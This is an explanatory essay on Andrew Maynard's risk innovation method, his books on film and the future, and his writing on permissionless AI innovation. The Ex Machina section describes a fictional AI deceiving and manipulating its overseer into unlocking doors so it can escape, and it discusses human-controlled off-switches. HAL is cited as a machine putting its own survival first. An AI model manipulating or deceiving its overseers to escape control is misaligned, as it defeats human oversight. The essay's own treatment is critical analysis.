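# Andrew Maynard's Risk Innovation Lab and his writing on artificial intelligence

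## Risk innovation: from nanotechnology safety to a planning method

Andrew Maynard is a physicist at Arizona State University (ASU) who works on the safety and social effects of new technologies. He took a doctorate in aerosol physics, the study of fine particles suspended in gas, at Cambridge in 1992. He then spent thirteen years with the British and American government bodies for workplace safety, five in Washington as chief science adviser to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, and five at the University of Michigan, where he directed the Risk Science Center (Maynard, 2025, *Curriculum Vitae*). He moved to ASU in August 2015 and set up the Risk Innovation Lab there. Risk innovation is Maynard's name for an approach that looks for threats to anything an organisation or its stakeholders value, including things nobody can measure. A stakeholder is anyone whose interests the organisation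 affects or depends on.

### From toxicology to public reaction

Nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of billionths of a metre. In a conventional risk assessment of a nanomaterial, toxicologists establish what harm it does at what dose, and exposure scientists measure how much of it people breathe in or swallow. Maynard did a good deal of this work. In the most cited paper on his list, a pilot study from 2008, the team introduced carbon nanotubes into the abdominal cavities of mice and saw damage resembling that from asbestos. *Safe handling of nanotechnology* (Maynard, 2006), written with thirteen co-authors, had already set out five "grand challenges" for fifteen years of safety research.

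Maynard (2009) called nanotechnology a test case for other emerging technologies and said its success depended on public engagement as well as risk research. He also came to doubt how his own field chose its problems. In *Is novelty in nanomaterials overrated when it comes to risk?*, an essay published in *Nature Nanotechnology* in 2014, Maynard (2015) asked whether the fixation on novel behaviour in materials hid some risks and exaggerated others.

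A product can pass every toxicity test and still fail because people distrust the company that makes it. In *The Ethical and Responsible Development and Application of Advanced Brain Machine Interfaces*, Maynard and Scragg (2019) cite the makers of genetically modified products, who learned painfully how quickly customers and communities can stop a business that neglects them. In Arizona State University's *Why Risk Innovation is critical to the futures we aspire to*, Maynard recalls that the student entrepreneurs he worked with at Michigan often faced social and political risks, and that they had no tools for dealing with them.

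This is a practitioner's judgement, and the evidence for it is thin. Maynard and Scragg concede that nobody has good quantitative evidence of how such risks affect innovation. They point instead to the troubles of Facebook, Google and Amazon, but these are awkward examples because all three have grown a great deal since 2019. Public anger can clearly harm a company, but it is less clear how often it destroys one.

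### From the Lab to the Nexus

Maynard made the general case in 2015, in an essay in *Nature Nanotechnology* and in related talks and articles. *For tech innovation to succeed, we need parallel innovation* (Maynard, 2015) begins with a Google project to make a pill that would release magnetic nanoparticles into the bloodstream to detect and manage disease. That November he gave a seminar at ASU's Consortium for Science, Policy and Outcomes (CSPO). According to the summary in CSPO's *Why we need Risk Innovation* (2015), he worried mainly about several technologies converging, rather than any single one, for instance when AI helps to design organisms and a cloud service edits the genes. Existing rules and professional communities each cover one field, so a combination can fall outside all of them, in what the summary calls a "risk Wild West".

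The ASU Risk Innovation Lab's *About the Risk Innovation Lab* describes risk innovation as "not a method, or a discipline" but a way of thinking. It sharply criticises risk professionals, claiming that their training has driven the creativity out of them. The Lab was meant to supply the missing imagination. Maynard's team nevertheless went on to develop a method. In 2017, with backing from ASU's entrepreneurship programme, the team launched the Risk Innovation Accelerator to give founders with little time or money something they could use. Renamed the Risk Innovation Nexus in 2019, it offered online courses, workshops and consultancy. Its seed funding ran out in 2020, but the worksheets stayed online, free to use.

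ASU's web pages are inconsistent about whether the Risk Innovation Nexus is still active. Arizona State University's *Risk Innovation Nexus* describes it in the past tense, but the home page of the ASU Risk Innovation Lab still describes the Lab as "actively working with entrepreneurs" through the Nexus. Maynard's curriculum vitae of December 2025 lists him as current director of both. It is most likely that the Nexus stopped as a staffed programme in 2020 and that the Lab continues mainly as a website and an entry in Maynard's biography. Since 2022 he has also directed ASU's Future of Being Human initiative, a programme on technology and society.

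By August 2026 Maynard had also moved to ASU's Thunderbird School of Global Management, as the ASU Future of Being Human initiative announced in *Future of Being Human moves to the Thunderbird School of Global Management*. The school lists him as professor of Advanced Technology Transitions. An older Arizona State University profile gives the same title but places him in the School for the Future of Innovation in Society, where he was based from 2015 until the move.

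### Risk as a threat to value

The method is based on defining risk as a threat to value, where value is anything someone considers worth having or keeping. This includes health, money and a clean environment, as it would in any risk assessment, but also dignity, privacy, identity and autonomy. It also includes value that does not exist yet, such as the profit or the cure that a new product might bring.

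The method also considers whose value is at stake. A company, which Maynard calls the enterprise, looks at its own aims and those of its stakeholders, grouped as investors, customers and communities. Maynard and Scragg give the example of a firm that develops military applications without consulting its staff. This threatens something the employees care about, so they leave, and the moral problem becomes a business problem. The method may reach founders who would skip a lecture on ethics, because it lists risks that could ruin their company.

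That puts risk innovation close to responsible innovation, the practice of considering a technology's social effects with the people it affects while it is still being developed. Supporters of the rival outlook, permissionless innovation, would allow new technologies by default and deal with problems as they appear. Maynard and Scragg are sympathetic to responsible innovation but think many such approaches are hard to turn into concrete actions inside a fast-moving company, so they offer a short list and a worksheet.

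The list has 18 "orphan risks", so named because organisations tend to disown them. They are hard to quantify and easy to ignore. The definitions below condense those of Maynard and Scragg.

| Domain | Orphan risk | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Social and ethical factors | Ethics | The business crosses the blurred line into unethical conduct |
| | Perception | People believe the technology threatens something important to them |
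| | Privacy | The business uses or misuses personal data |
| | Social justice and equity | The product disadvantages part of society |
| | Social trends | Norms, expectations or habits shift |
| | Worldview | The product collides with deeply held beliefs |
| Unintended consequences of emerging technologies | Black swan events | Something very unlikely happens, with large effects |
| | Co-opted tech | Others use the product against its makers' intention |
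| | Health and environment | A novel product causes novel harm |
| | Intergenerational impacts | Effects pass from one generation to another |
| | Loss of agency | People or organisations lose the power to act for themselves |
| | Product lifecycle | Sourcing, manufacture, use or disposal does damage |
| Organizations and systems | Bad actors | Some enterprises behave badly or cause unacceptable harm |
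| | Geopolitics | The business has no plan for a changing international scene |
| | Governance and regulation | Laws and policies change |
| | Organizational values and culture | Practice conflicts with what founders and staff believe in |
| | Reputation and trust | The business misjudges how its conduct affects trust |
| | Standards | The business ignores evolving codes, guidelines and norms |

The team based the list on problems that technology founders struggle with and left out most risks for which good tools already exist, such as cyber security. Some entries are causes (geopolitics), others are harms (health and environment), and others are consequences of almost anything on the list (reputation and trust). One leak of customer data could fall under five headings. This overlap is harmless for a founder looking for ideas, but it is a problem for anyone counting risks.

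### The Planner, with an illustration

The basic tool is the Risk Innovation Planner. Maynard, Oye and colleagues (2024), in *Successfully Bridging Innovation and Application*, describe it as a two-page online worksheet that takes one to two hours. Users

1. identify what matters most to the enterprise, its investors, its customers and its communities;
2. match each of these areas of value with the orphan risks that could threaten it;
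3. work out how those threats could become obstacles for the enterprise;
4. decide what to do next.

Users deliberately limit the number of entries. In a worked example on brain implants like those Elon Musk's company Neuralink develops, Maynard and Scragg allowed three areas of value per group to avoid what they call paralysis by analysis. The densest cluster of risks on their map fell under organisations and systems, which suggested to them that the company and its regulators could do more harm to the technology than the electrodes could.

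Suppose a start-up sells an AI tutor to schools. In the first step, the founders write down that they want pupils to learn more and want to lead the market. Their investors want a high return and a product that works as promised. The customers are schools and parents, who want accurate teaching, a fair price and privacy for children. The communities include teachers, who want decent work and a say in their classrooms, and families who cannot afford a private tutor and hope for a more equal chance.

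The founders can use the Nexus's question cards for the second step. The example card in Arizona State University's *Orphan risks* concerns changing rules and norms on personal data, and leads to six orphan risks: governance and regulation, standards, reputation and trust, privacy, social trends, and loss of agency. All six apply to a product that records children's mistakes. The founders add co-opted tech, because pupils may have the tutor do their homework, and social justice and equity, because the tutor may work worse for children with poor internet access or a different first language.

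The third step reveals a conflict between the company, which wants to keep every conversation to improve the product and please investors, and parents, who want the records deleted. If a parent discovers the archive and complains to the press, a school district may cancel its contract, and others may follow. Loss of agency hurts the company more slowly, because teachers who cannot control what the tutor covers will stop recommending it. In the fourth step, the founders decide to delete conversations at the end of each term, give teachers control of the syllabus, and try the product in a school with old equipment before selling it elsewhere.

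In one morning, the founders have made three sensible decisions, and a spreadsheet of costs and probabilities might not have led them to any of these. But they still do not know how likely the scandal is, or whether to spend more on the archive than on the syllabus. They also guessed what parents and teachers want, because the worksheet does not require them to ask. A founder can complete the Planner alone, although responsible innovation, in the usual sense, involves the people affected.

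### The biopreservation study

Maynard and four co-authors tried the method on a larger group in a study published in the *Journal of Law, Medicine & Ethics* in fall 2024. Earlier users had been single organisations, mostly start-ups. His co-authors were Marissa Scragg, also of ASU, Kenneth Oye of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Tim Tripp and Susan Wolf of the University of Minnesota.

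The setting was ATP-Bio, a US research centre that develops ways to keep cells, organs and whole organisms viable in storage for longer. The method suits this field because success could create problems. Hospitals have built the system for sharing donor hearts around the few hours a heart lasts. If hearts lasted much longer, the rules about who receives them would need rewriting, and people with a stake in the current system might resist.

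The team invited 18 of the centre's 36 partner organisations, which include companies, non-profits, government agencies and museums. Sixteen took part, sending 17 people. Each person attended one of three 90-minute workshops, on food systems, human health or biodiversity. Each workshop had four to eight people. After a short introduction, participants had 15 minutes to list what enterprises, investors, customers and communities value, with a menu of 73 suggestions to draw on. They then had 15 minutes to match those values with the 18 orphan risks.

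Afterwards, the researchers rewrote the participants' notes as full sentences where necessary, grouped the values by theme, and counted how often each risk came up. They rescaled each workshop's counts to run from 1 for the least common risk to 10 for the most common.

| Workshop | Orphan risks scoring above 5 |
|---|---|
| Food systems | Black swan events; governance and regulation; perception |
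| Human health | Bad actors; black swan events; ethics; governance and regulation; health and environment; loss of agency; perception; product lifecycle; reputation and trust; social justice and equity |
| Biodiversity | Bad actors; black swan events; co-opted tech; ethics; governance and regulation; health and environment; product lifecycle; reputation and trust |

Only "black swan events" and "governance and regulation" exceeded 5 in all three workshops, and the authors suspect that participants used the first as a catch-all for risks they could not foresee. Privacy mattered less in the biodiversity workshop than in the other two, which is unsurprising because the work involved fish embryos. The authors take the longer lists for health and biodiversity as a sign that participants in those workshops saw a wider range of relevant risks.

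The scores can also be interpreted differently because of how they are calculated. Each score is relative to the most common risk in the same workshop, so one very popular answer lowers all the others. The counts also combine mentions across all four stakeholder groups, so one participant who named ethics for every group could raise its score several times. With as few as four people in a workshop, one person's answers could change the ranking.

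Maynard and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the method was "highly effective in providing insights" that will help people develop these technologies, though they add that they did not design the study to prove positive impact. Even as a claim about insights rather than impact, this is too strong. The participants received a list of 18 risks and a worksheet for matching them with values, so it is unsurprising that they produced a map of risks. They also store human organs for a living and had probably thought about ethics and regulation before. To show that the map contained insights, the researchers would have needed to know what participants already worried about, or what a similar group would have written on a blank sheet of paper, but they report neither.

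The coding was subjective by design, as the article acknowledges, and the three researchers who checked it had all been at the workshops. Maynard and Scragg, who developed the method, also led the sessions. Wolf and Tripp hold leading posts in the centre, whose grant supported the article. None of this is improper, and the article discloses it, but nobody in the process had a reason to look for failure. The workshops also used a two-step protocol, listing values and matching them with risks, and barely used the later half of the Planner, where users turn a map into obstacles and decisions.

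The study supports a smaller but still useful conclusion, that busy people from different organisations can fill in the worksheets in an hour and a half, though the authors think they needed longer, and that the results differ between fields in ways that mostly make sense. It is unknown whether anyone then acted differently. The authors also say the method is unlikely to do harm, but this is untested, and a company could take a completed worksheet as evidence that it had dealt with its ethics.

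### Beside enterprise risk management

Large organisations have a standard way to handle risk across all their activities, called enterprise risk management. Staff usually keep a register of risks, rate each for likelihood and severity, assign it to a named person, choose controls, and report to the board periodically. Maynard and colleagues present risk innovation as a complement that addresses the less conventional risks these systems overlook.

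Conventional risk management can also cover orphan risks, so the contrast in subject matter is weaker than it first looks. ISO 31000, the international standard on risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and an objective can be anything, including public trust. Corporate risk registers commonly include reputation, and a large company could add all 18 orphan risks to its register.

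The methods differ more in what their users have to do. People using a register must rank the risks and make someone responsible for each one, and next year's board can see whether a rating has changed. But they tend to favour risks they can quantify, and a start-up with four employees may never begin a register. The Planner takes a morning, and its users start by asking who could be hurt or angered, a question that may never come up with a register. However, it doesn't produce a ranking that two people could be expected to agree on, and it leaves follow-up to the user. A growing company would do well to start with the Planner and then move the risks it finds into a register, so that someone is responsible for them.

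### The 2018 case for existential risk

Maynard has also applied risk innovation to much larger risks. In 2018 he spoke at a Cambridge conference on catastrophic risk, including existential risks, which threaten human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. According to a summary by the host, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, he argued that technologies such as gene editing and artificial intelligence create risks that lie outside many conventional frameworks, and that this gap is especially clear where new capabilities make an existential catastrophe more likely. He concluded that businesses, governments and others need equally radical innovation in how they think about risk, and that risk innovation, "more a mindset than a methodology", encourages it.

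Part of this applies well to human extinction. Insurers and toxicologists learn from past cases, and human extinction has none. Treating risk as a threat to value also makes people say what they fear losing, which may be lives, a culture, or all future generations. People who disagree about that will disagree about which dangers to tackle first. But the argument shows at most that older tools are inadequate, not that risk innovation works better. Describing risk innovation as a mindset avoids most objections, but it also removes most of the idea's content.

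The Planner itself transfers badly. It works because stakeholders can hurt a company that harms them. When customers leave, regulators intervene or employees resign, the company changes course out of self-interest. Future generations can do none of these things to a company today, and nobody can after an extinction. A company may also profit from a danger that falls almost wholly on other people, in which case a worksheet filled in honestly would show little threat to the company. The Lab's general attitude to risk is a further difficulty. Its ASU Risk Innovation Lab text says that people should manage risk rather than eliminate it, with the joke that "the only way to avoid risk completely is to be dead". This is good advice for a founder, because someone can try again after a product fails, but nobody could try again after an extinction.

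Extinction would fit most naturally under black swan events on the list of 18, along with any other unlikely disaster. When that box filled up in the brain-implant example, Maynard and Scragg advised the company to stay agile enough to avoid unexpected obstacles. A developer of a dangerous pathogen or an uncontrollable AI system would have to prevent the event, which would require estimates of probability, agreed limits and someone with the authority to stop the work, none of which the Planner contains.

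## Two books on technology and the future, 2018 to 2020

In August 2018, Maynard announced the publication of *Films from the Future*, a book for general readers about the ethics of new technology. Each of its twelve main chapters starts with a science fiction film, then discusses real research that resembles something in the plot and the problems that research raises. Several of the plots depend on what the Risk Innovation Planner calls orphan risks.

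| Chapter | Film | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | *Jurassic Park* | Genetic engineering and bringing back extinct species |
| 3 | *Never Let Me Go* | Human cloning |
| 4 | *Minority Report* | Predicting crime |
| 5 | *Limitless* | Drugs that sharpen the mind |
| 6 | *Elysium* | Printed organs and unequal access to medicine |
| 7 | *Ghost in the Shell* | Altering the human body with machines |
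| 8 | *Ex Machina* | Artificial intelligence |
| 9 | *Transcendence* | The singularity and resistance to technology |
| 10 | *The Man in the White Suit* | Nanotechnology and new materials |
| 11 | *Inferno* | Engineered viruses |
| 12 | *The Day After Tomorrow* | Climate change |
| 13 | *Contact* | Life beyond Earth and the limits of science |

### Why films

Maynard traces the idea to 1 January 1982, when he was sixteen and watched *2001: A Space Odyssey* on television. HAL, the spaceship's computer, left him thinking about machines that might put their own survival above that of the people who built them. In the book's opening chapter, available on Perlego as *In the Beginning*, he says it took him another thirty years to see how useful films could be for thinking about technology.

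Maynard gives several reasons for using films. Scriptwriters can ignore what is technically possible today, so they can show a society living with a technology that engineers have not finished. Films also get past people's settled opinions. Viewers need no qualifications, and someone who failed at school can enjoy a film as much as a Nobel laureate can, so watching one such as *Never Let Me Go* can start a discussion of the same case among a mixed group. This matters to Maynard because he thinks everyone affected by a technology has a part in deciding its future, especially people whom scientists and engineers tend to overlook.

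Neither scientific accuracy nor the quality of the film matters much to this purpose. Maynard left out *Blade Runner* and *The Matrix* because they did not fit the story he wanted to tell about biotechnology, computing and materials, and he kept some films that critics disliked because they filled a gap in that story. He also admits that he enjoys all twelve. The films share the theme of convergence, the combination of separate technologies, which had already worried him in his 2015 seminar.

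### *Minority Report* and predictive policing

In Steven Spielberg's 2002 film *Minority Report*, three seers in Washington foresee murders, and police arrest the would-be killers before they act. The system seems perfect until the seers foresee a murder by the head of the police unit. He flees and learns that the seers sometimes disagree.

The real-world counterpart is predictive policing, in which software uses past records to estimate where crime will happen or who will commit it. Katina Michael, a computing professor at ASU, discusses the parallel in Technology and Society's *Films from the Future* (2020), a review of the book. She mentions commercial systems such as PredPol and Palantir but describes what they do as retrospective analysis of crime hot spots, which is very different from identifying a murderer before the crime.

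The film nevertheless shows well how acting on a prediction can make it hard to check. Once the police arrest someone, nobody can know whether they would have committed the murder. Software that sends officers to particular streets has a related problem. Officers record more crime where they patrol, and the software uses those records to send more officers to the same streets, so a biased forecast can appear correct.

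The film is much weaker on where the bias comes from. Scannell, in *This is Not Minority Report*, starts from the activist Shaun King's argument that racist policing produces bad data, so any program that learns from the data will be racist too. Scannell accepts this but says the framing invites the reply that, if biased data were the only problem, a department could try to correct the data and carry on. Correcting the data would not settle the question in *Minority Report*, which is whether the state may punish people for something they have not done. But Spielberg's seers have no training data, so a viewer could watch the whole film without thinking about the police records of a poor neighbourhood.

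### *Ex Machina* and manipulation

In *Ex Machina* (2015), Nathan, a billionaire who founded a search engine, invites Caleb, a young employee, to his remote house for a week to test a robot named Ava. The test is a version of the Turing test, which a machine passes if a person cannot distinguish it from a human being. Caleb can see that Ava is a machine, so the test is whether he will treat her as a person anyway.

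Nathan chose Caleb because Caleb was lonely, and designed Ava's face to suit the tastes revealed by Caleb's internet searches. Ava causes power cuts that switch off the cameras, and uses the privacy to tell Caleb that Nathan is lying to him. Caleb falls for her and reprograms the locks. Ava escapes, Nathan dies, and Caleb is left shut in the house. In the experiment Nathan had planned, Ava was to find a way out by using Caleb. A line quoted in Bright Lights Film Journal's *A Good Game of Chess* lists "self-awareness, imagination, manipulation, sexuality, empathy" among the means.

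Maynard recorded a reading from this chapter and described its subject as AI and superintelligence, or machines far more intelligent than people. The chapter's subtitle, "AI and the Art of Manipulation", refers to a danger that could arrive sooner. To pose this danger, Ava needs information about one man, some skill at predicting how he will react, and a goal he would not share if he understood it, but she does not have to be better than people at everything. Nathan's locks hold until Caleb, who can reprogram them, changes sides. Any plan to control a dangerous AI system by putting a person in charge of the switch has to account for what the system might say to that person.

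How far this applies to real systems depends on what counts as manipulation. Ava wants to escape and deceives Caleb on purpose. If manipulation requires such a purpose, the film is relevant only to machines that have goals and can plan. But software that adjusts itself to keep people watching can find and exploit their weaknesses without a plan, because it repeats whatever held their attention. Ava also has a body and a single victim. A chatbot lacks that physical appeal, but it can hold millions of conversations, and its developers can learn from them which answers people like. Maynard returned to machine influence in 2026 with a hypothesis about chatbots that does not depend on any intent to deceive.

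Alex Garland, who wrote and directed *Ex Machina*, did not intend the film as a forecast. He called himself "just an interested layman" in Popular Science's *Writer/Director Alex Garland Discusses His Latest AI-Inspired Film 'Ex Machina'*, though he had taken his inspiration from a book by Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics.

### *Transcendence* and the singularity

In *Transcendence* (2014), Will Caster, an AI researcher, is dying after an attack by an anti-technology group. His wife, Evelyn, copies his mind into a computer and connects it to the internet. The copy gains enormous power, partly through tiny machines that can repair and control human bodies. Evelyn eventually turns against it, and an alliance of former enemies persuades the copy to accept a virus that destroys it and brings down the internet.

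The idea behind the film is the singularity hypothesis. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, sets it out as a chain:

1. artificial agents become able to improve their own intelligence;
2. their intelligence then grows at an accelerating rate;
3. they soon become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the people who made them;
4. human history reaches a break, after which people's fate depends largely on how they deal with these agents.

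The argument depends mostly on the second step, because self-improvement alone does not produce an intelligence explosion. Growth accelerates if each gain in intelligence makes the next one easier, but it may be steady or fade if each gain is harder to find than the last or has to wait for new chips and slow experiments. Thorstad also recalls that the hypothesis irritated a panel of experts who considered it. The film does not explain how Caster's copy becomes vastly more capable within a few scenes.

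Maynard said the extract he recorded from this chapter was about Luddism. The original Luddites were English textile workers who broke machinery in the 1810s because of what employers were doing to their wages and their trade. In the film, their successors are terrorists, but they are right about the danger, and the government ends up working with them. Whether or not the second step is true, a reader who comes to the singularity this way has to think about who is entitled to refuse a technology and what they may do if nobody listens.

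Maynard's views on superintelligence in 2018 were cautious in some respects and bold in others. In the Perlego chapter he wrote that people were "already creating artificial intelligence systems that can operate faster and smarter than any human". In 2018 this was true only of narrow tasks such as playing Go. At the Cambridge conference he treated AI as one of several technologies whose new capabilities could make an existential catastrophe more likely. Neither statement commits him to an intelligence explosion or a date for one. He was concerned that technology was moving faster than people's ability to handle it responsibly, which could be true at almost any level of machine intelligence.

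By late 2026, his sentence about machines needs much less qualification. General-purpose models have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. The first step of the chain has therefore partly happened, but researchers still disagree about the second.

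### Vivid risks and likely ones

Films make some dangers easy to picture, and people tend to overrate those dangers because an event seems more likely when an example comes readily to mind. Psychologists call this the availability heuristic. Screenwriters also need conflict, a few strong characters and an ending within two hours. A robot that locks a man in a house suits them better than a benefits office that wrongly rejects one applicant in fifty for ten years, although the benefits office may hurt far more people.

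Detail makes this worse, because each event a writer adds can make a story more convincing while making the whole less probable. Suppose the plot of *Transcendence* needs five things to happen in turn: someone copies a mind, the copy works, it improves itself, it escapes onto the internet, and it takes control. If each has an even chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of all five is about 3 per cent. Few viewers who accepted those even chances would put the overall chance so low.

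The title of the film *Minority Report* has become shorthand for any kind of predictive policing and carries a sense of dread, according to the ABA Journal. In *Precog visions*, Glenhaber and Sridharan (2025) examined how technology journalists use the film when they write about gesture-controlled computers, targeted advertising and predictive policing. They argue that science fiction helps to shape technologies socially as well as depicting them. If so, *Films from the Future* doesn't give its readers a neutral picture of what might come.

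Maynard answers in the opening chapter that films are useful if people view them "with a good dose of critical thinking". He starts with each film and then turns to the evidence. Michael, in her Technology and Society review, thinks he does this well. She praises his mix of peer-reviewed papers and journalism, and says these sources support claims that a sceptic might otherwise dismiss as remote. Avin offers a more general defence in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, a survey of tools for thinking about where AI may lead. Avin grants that none of these tools can reliably predict the future of AI, but says they can still help people consider a wider range of futures.

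This is a good defence of films as a source of possibilities, but it does not help anyone decide which possibilities deserve money and attention. The orphan risks had the same weakness. Films can also narrow the range of possibilities people consider. Michael points out that *Minority Report* missed smartphones and social media entirely. Someone who prepared for the future it showed would have worried about scanners on the walls and might have ignored the phones people were about to carry everywhere. Maynard narrowed the range further by dropping good films that did not fit his story. A teacher using the book could correct for some of this by asking, after each film, what a dull version of the same technology would do to people, and who would be hurt in ways that nobody makes films about.

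Michael's review is otherwise warm. She calls the book one of the best summaries of its subject she has come across and recommends it for interdisciplinary courses. Her only complaints are that it has no pictures and too few quotations from the films. She teaches at Maynard's university, which affects how much weight her strong praise deserves. Her claim that readers know "instinctively" which technological paths are destructive goes too far. Cloning for organs is easy to condemn, but drugs that improve concentration are harder to judge, and the book is most useful where instinct gives no clear answer.

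Maynard has kept using the method. In a July 2024 newsletter post, he argued that every undergraduate should take at least one course that shows complete science fiction films in class, though he conceded that this may look like an inefficient use of time.

### *Future Rising*

The second book, *Future Rising*, came out in October 2020, during the coronavirus pandemic. It consists of sixty short reflections and, unlike the first book, does not use films. According to Open Road Media's *Future Rising*, Maynard begins with the Big Bang, follows the emergence of intelligent life, and then asks what makes human beings able to imagine different futures and bring them about. In ASU College of Global Futures' *Eight things about Future Rising that may surprise you!* (2020), Maynard called the book possibly one of the most important things he had published and certainly the most personal, but denied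 that it was "intellectually weighty".

Maynard argues that people can picture a future and act on what they picture, and that their actions help cause the future that arrives. Because they can do this knowingly, they are answerable for the result. "That comes with a lot of responsibility," he said in ASU News' *Maynard publishes new book* (2020), adding that people who set out to change the future have to do it "smartly". He presents the future as something like a personal possession in the reader's care. This extends the idea, already part of risk innovation, that value can be at risk before it exists.

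Maynard does not assume that the future will improve by itself. In ASU News' *'Future Rising' looks back to design for the future* (2020), he said that people were getting better at innovating and curing disease, but were not doing so well on happiness, poverty and sanitation. He was too gloomy about the poverty trend, since the number of people in extreme poverty worldwide fell by more than half between 1990 and 2019, though hundreds of millions remained. He had a stronger case when he said that past success guarantees nothing, because in a complex system "one slight slip" can lead to chaos.

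That last claim is a problem for his own argument, because people are usually responsible for what they could have foreseen. If a small slip can have chaotic results, people cannot foresee much of what follows from their actions, and it seems harsh to hold them responsible for it. Maynard could reply that unpredictability changes their duty but doesn't remove it. Someone who cannot foresee the results of an action can still try it on a small scale first, watch for harm and keep a way to reverse it. This is sensible, and close to what he recommends to companies, but it applies far more to some people than to others. The image of the future as a personal possession hides the difference between the head of a large technology company, who can change the future of millions, and most readers, who can change very little of it except by acting together.

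The book is about humanity's relationship with the future in general, and AI has a minor place in it as one of the technologies that may shape that future. The interviewer in Fronteras Desk's radio item *'Future Rising'* gave AI more prominence by asking how far humanity would drive the future and how far technology and AI would.

Published comment on Maynard's *Future Rising* comes largely from people involved in promoting it. Ramona Pringle, a professor at Ryerson University in Toronto, called it "thoughtful and thought-provoking" in an endorsement on a bookseller's page. Endorsements are meant to sell books, so hers is little evidence of whether the argument holds.

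## Generative AI, responsible innovation and universities: the writing since 2022

Maynard launched ASU's Future of Being Human initiative in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. He has published most of his writing since then in a Substack newsletter, *The Future of Being Human*, and much of it concerns generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request. In his introduction to the newsletter, he asks for spaces where people can discuss the future without having their ideas "measured against rigid ideologies". The posts are mostly short essays in which he tries out a new tool, reacts to a policy or explores a worry. He and Sean Leahy discuss many of the same topics on their podcast, *Modem Futura*.

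### Permissionless innovation

In early 2025 Maynard published *AI and the lure of permissionless innovation*, a post criticising the rival outlook to responsible innovation. In the summary on the ASU Future of Being Human initiative's website, he asks what could possibly go wrong "as we prize the guardrails of responsibility off" AI. He had raised the same worry in 2018, in the *Ex Machina* chapter of *Films from the Future*, and the post's title repeats a section heading from that chapter. The film's Nathan is a good example of a permissionless innovator, since he builds Ava in private and answers to nobody. By 2025 the worry also applied to governments. That July, Maynard wrote that the White House's AI Action Plan put speed, power and American supremacy ahead of almost everything else.

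Maynard's main argument is clearest in a talk he gave in Washington in December 2023. According to ASU News' *Professor argues for risk-innovation framework in responsible AI advancement* (2024), he asked what happens when consequences emerge much faster than people can "innovate our way out of them". Anyone who plans to fix problems as they appear assumes there will be time to notice the harm, trace it to the product, find a remedy and get companies to adopt it.

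Suppose a product has a fault that harms one user in a hundred and is repaired after two years. If the product gains 100,000 users evenly over ten years, 20,000 people will have used it before the repair, and 200 of them will have been harmed. If it gains all 100,000 in the first month, the fault will harm 1,000. The slides for Maynard's talk, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2023), go straight from the remark that AI is not new to OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT, which spread much more like the second product.

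Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, has made the fullest case on the other side. In a 2022 essay on the Technology Liberation Front blog, he compares the choice of a legal default to a traffic light. Under a red light, developers must show that a product is safe before releasing it. Under a green light, they may release it unless someone shows a good reason to stop them. He allows for many hybrids of the two but wants the default set close to green. In *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, Thierer, Castillo and Russell recommend against precautionary rules while the technology is young, unless there is a compelling case that it will do serious harm.

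One reason for this default is that the harm caution does is hard to see. When a regulator blocks a good medical system, the patients it would have saved never find out, whereas the victims of a dangerous one it approves can complain. In an interview with the investment firm a16z, Thierer also credits the success of American internet companies to a policy of innovating first and regulating only where existing laws fall short. Existing laws still apply under a green light, so fraud and negligence remain illegal when someone commits them with a chatbot.

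Rules can also strengthen the companies they are supposed to restrain. Howard (2023) argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that strict licensing of AI models would concentrate power in a few hands, and that society also needs the means to defend itself. A large company can afford a licence more easily than a university laboratory can, which is a serious problem for anyone who distrusts both AI companies and permissionless innovation.

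Thierer also has an answer to the arithmetic above. A product that spreads in a month delivers its benefits in a month too, and a developer can repair software for every user at once. If a chatbot gives wrong advice about a drug dose, the company may be able to correct it overnight. But nobody can recall a pathogen's design, or a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Maynard's argument is strongest for harms like these, where the lesson from the first failure may come too late, and much weaker for minor ones, such as an irritating writing assistant. The Digital Speaker's *AI Without a Safety Net*, a short response to his post, makes a similar point about mistakes that may be irreversible.

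Thierer's exception for serious harm does not fully solve this problem. Someone has to make the compelling case before the harm happens, usually without access to the model, while the developer holds most of the evidence. But Maynard's argument doesn't establish what a government should do instead. It could require tests before release, insurance, a licence, or only a plan for withdrawing the product, and these would have very different effects on the small developers Howard worries about.

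Hoffman is less obviously opposed to Maynard than Thierer is. In an extract from their 2025 book *Superagency* on the Porchlight Books website, he and Greg Beato write that "prohibition or constraint alone is never enough". The word "alone" leaves room for some constraint, and they want a humanist compass to guide development. Maynard could accept most of that, but he and Hoffman disagree about how much constraint should be in place before a product reaches the public.

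Both camps sometimes caricature their opponents. Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir, in the Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, complain that some policymakers in Britain and the United States treat precaution as Luddism. Thierer, in another essay for the Technology Liberation Front, lists dark films that he believes feed public fear of AI, though he enjoys many of them. The list includes *Ex Machina* and *Transcendence*, and Maynard had based a chapter on each.

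### Care after release

In a related post from the same months, Maynard discusses what he calls the "hard" concept of care. According to the *Responsible Innovation* page of ASU's Future of Being Human initiative, he asks whether a lack of care in developing and using technologies could turn "us and our creations" into monsters.

The philosopher Bruno Latour had already made a similar connection. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Monsters of Bruno Latour* explains that, in his reading of *Frankenstein*, the scientist does wrong by abandoning his creature rather than by making it. Groves, a researcher at Cardiff University, makes the idea more practical. He treats care as a set of habits and dispositions that people exercise while working on a technology, and denies that it is mere "motherhood and apple pie".

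Care covers what a company does after releasing a product, which the argument about permission leaves out. Permission is a decision at one moment. A company could obtain it and then neglect its product for the next ten years, or release the same product without asking anyone and still watch for harm, answer complaints and withdraw it when necessary. Thierer could welcome this kind of care, since it doesn't require anyone to delay a release.

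Every company says it cares, so for the idea to be hard in more than name, an outsider would need to check for actions a careless company would not take, such as paying staff to investigate complaints or giving up revenue to fix a fault. The Risk Innovation Planner could help a company find what it ought to care about, but it would not show if the company had stopped caring.

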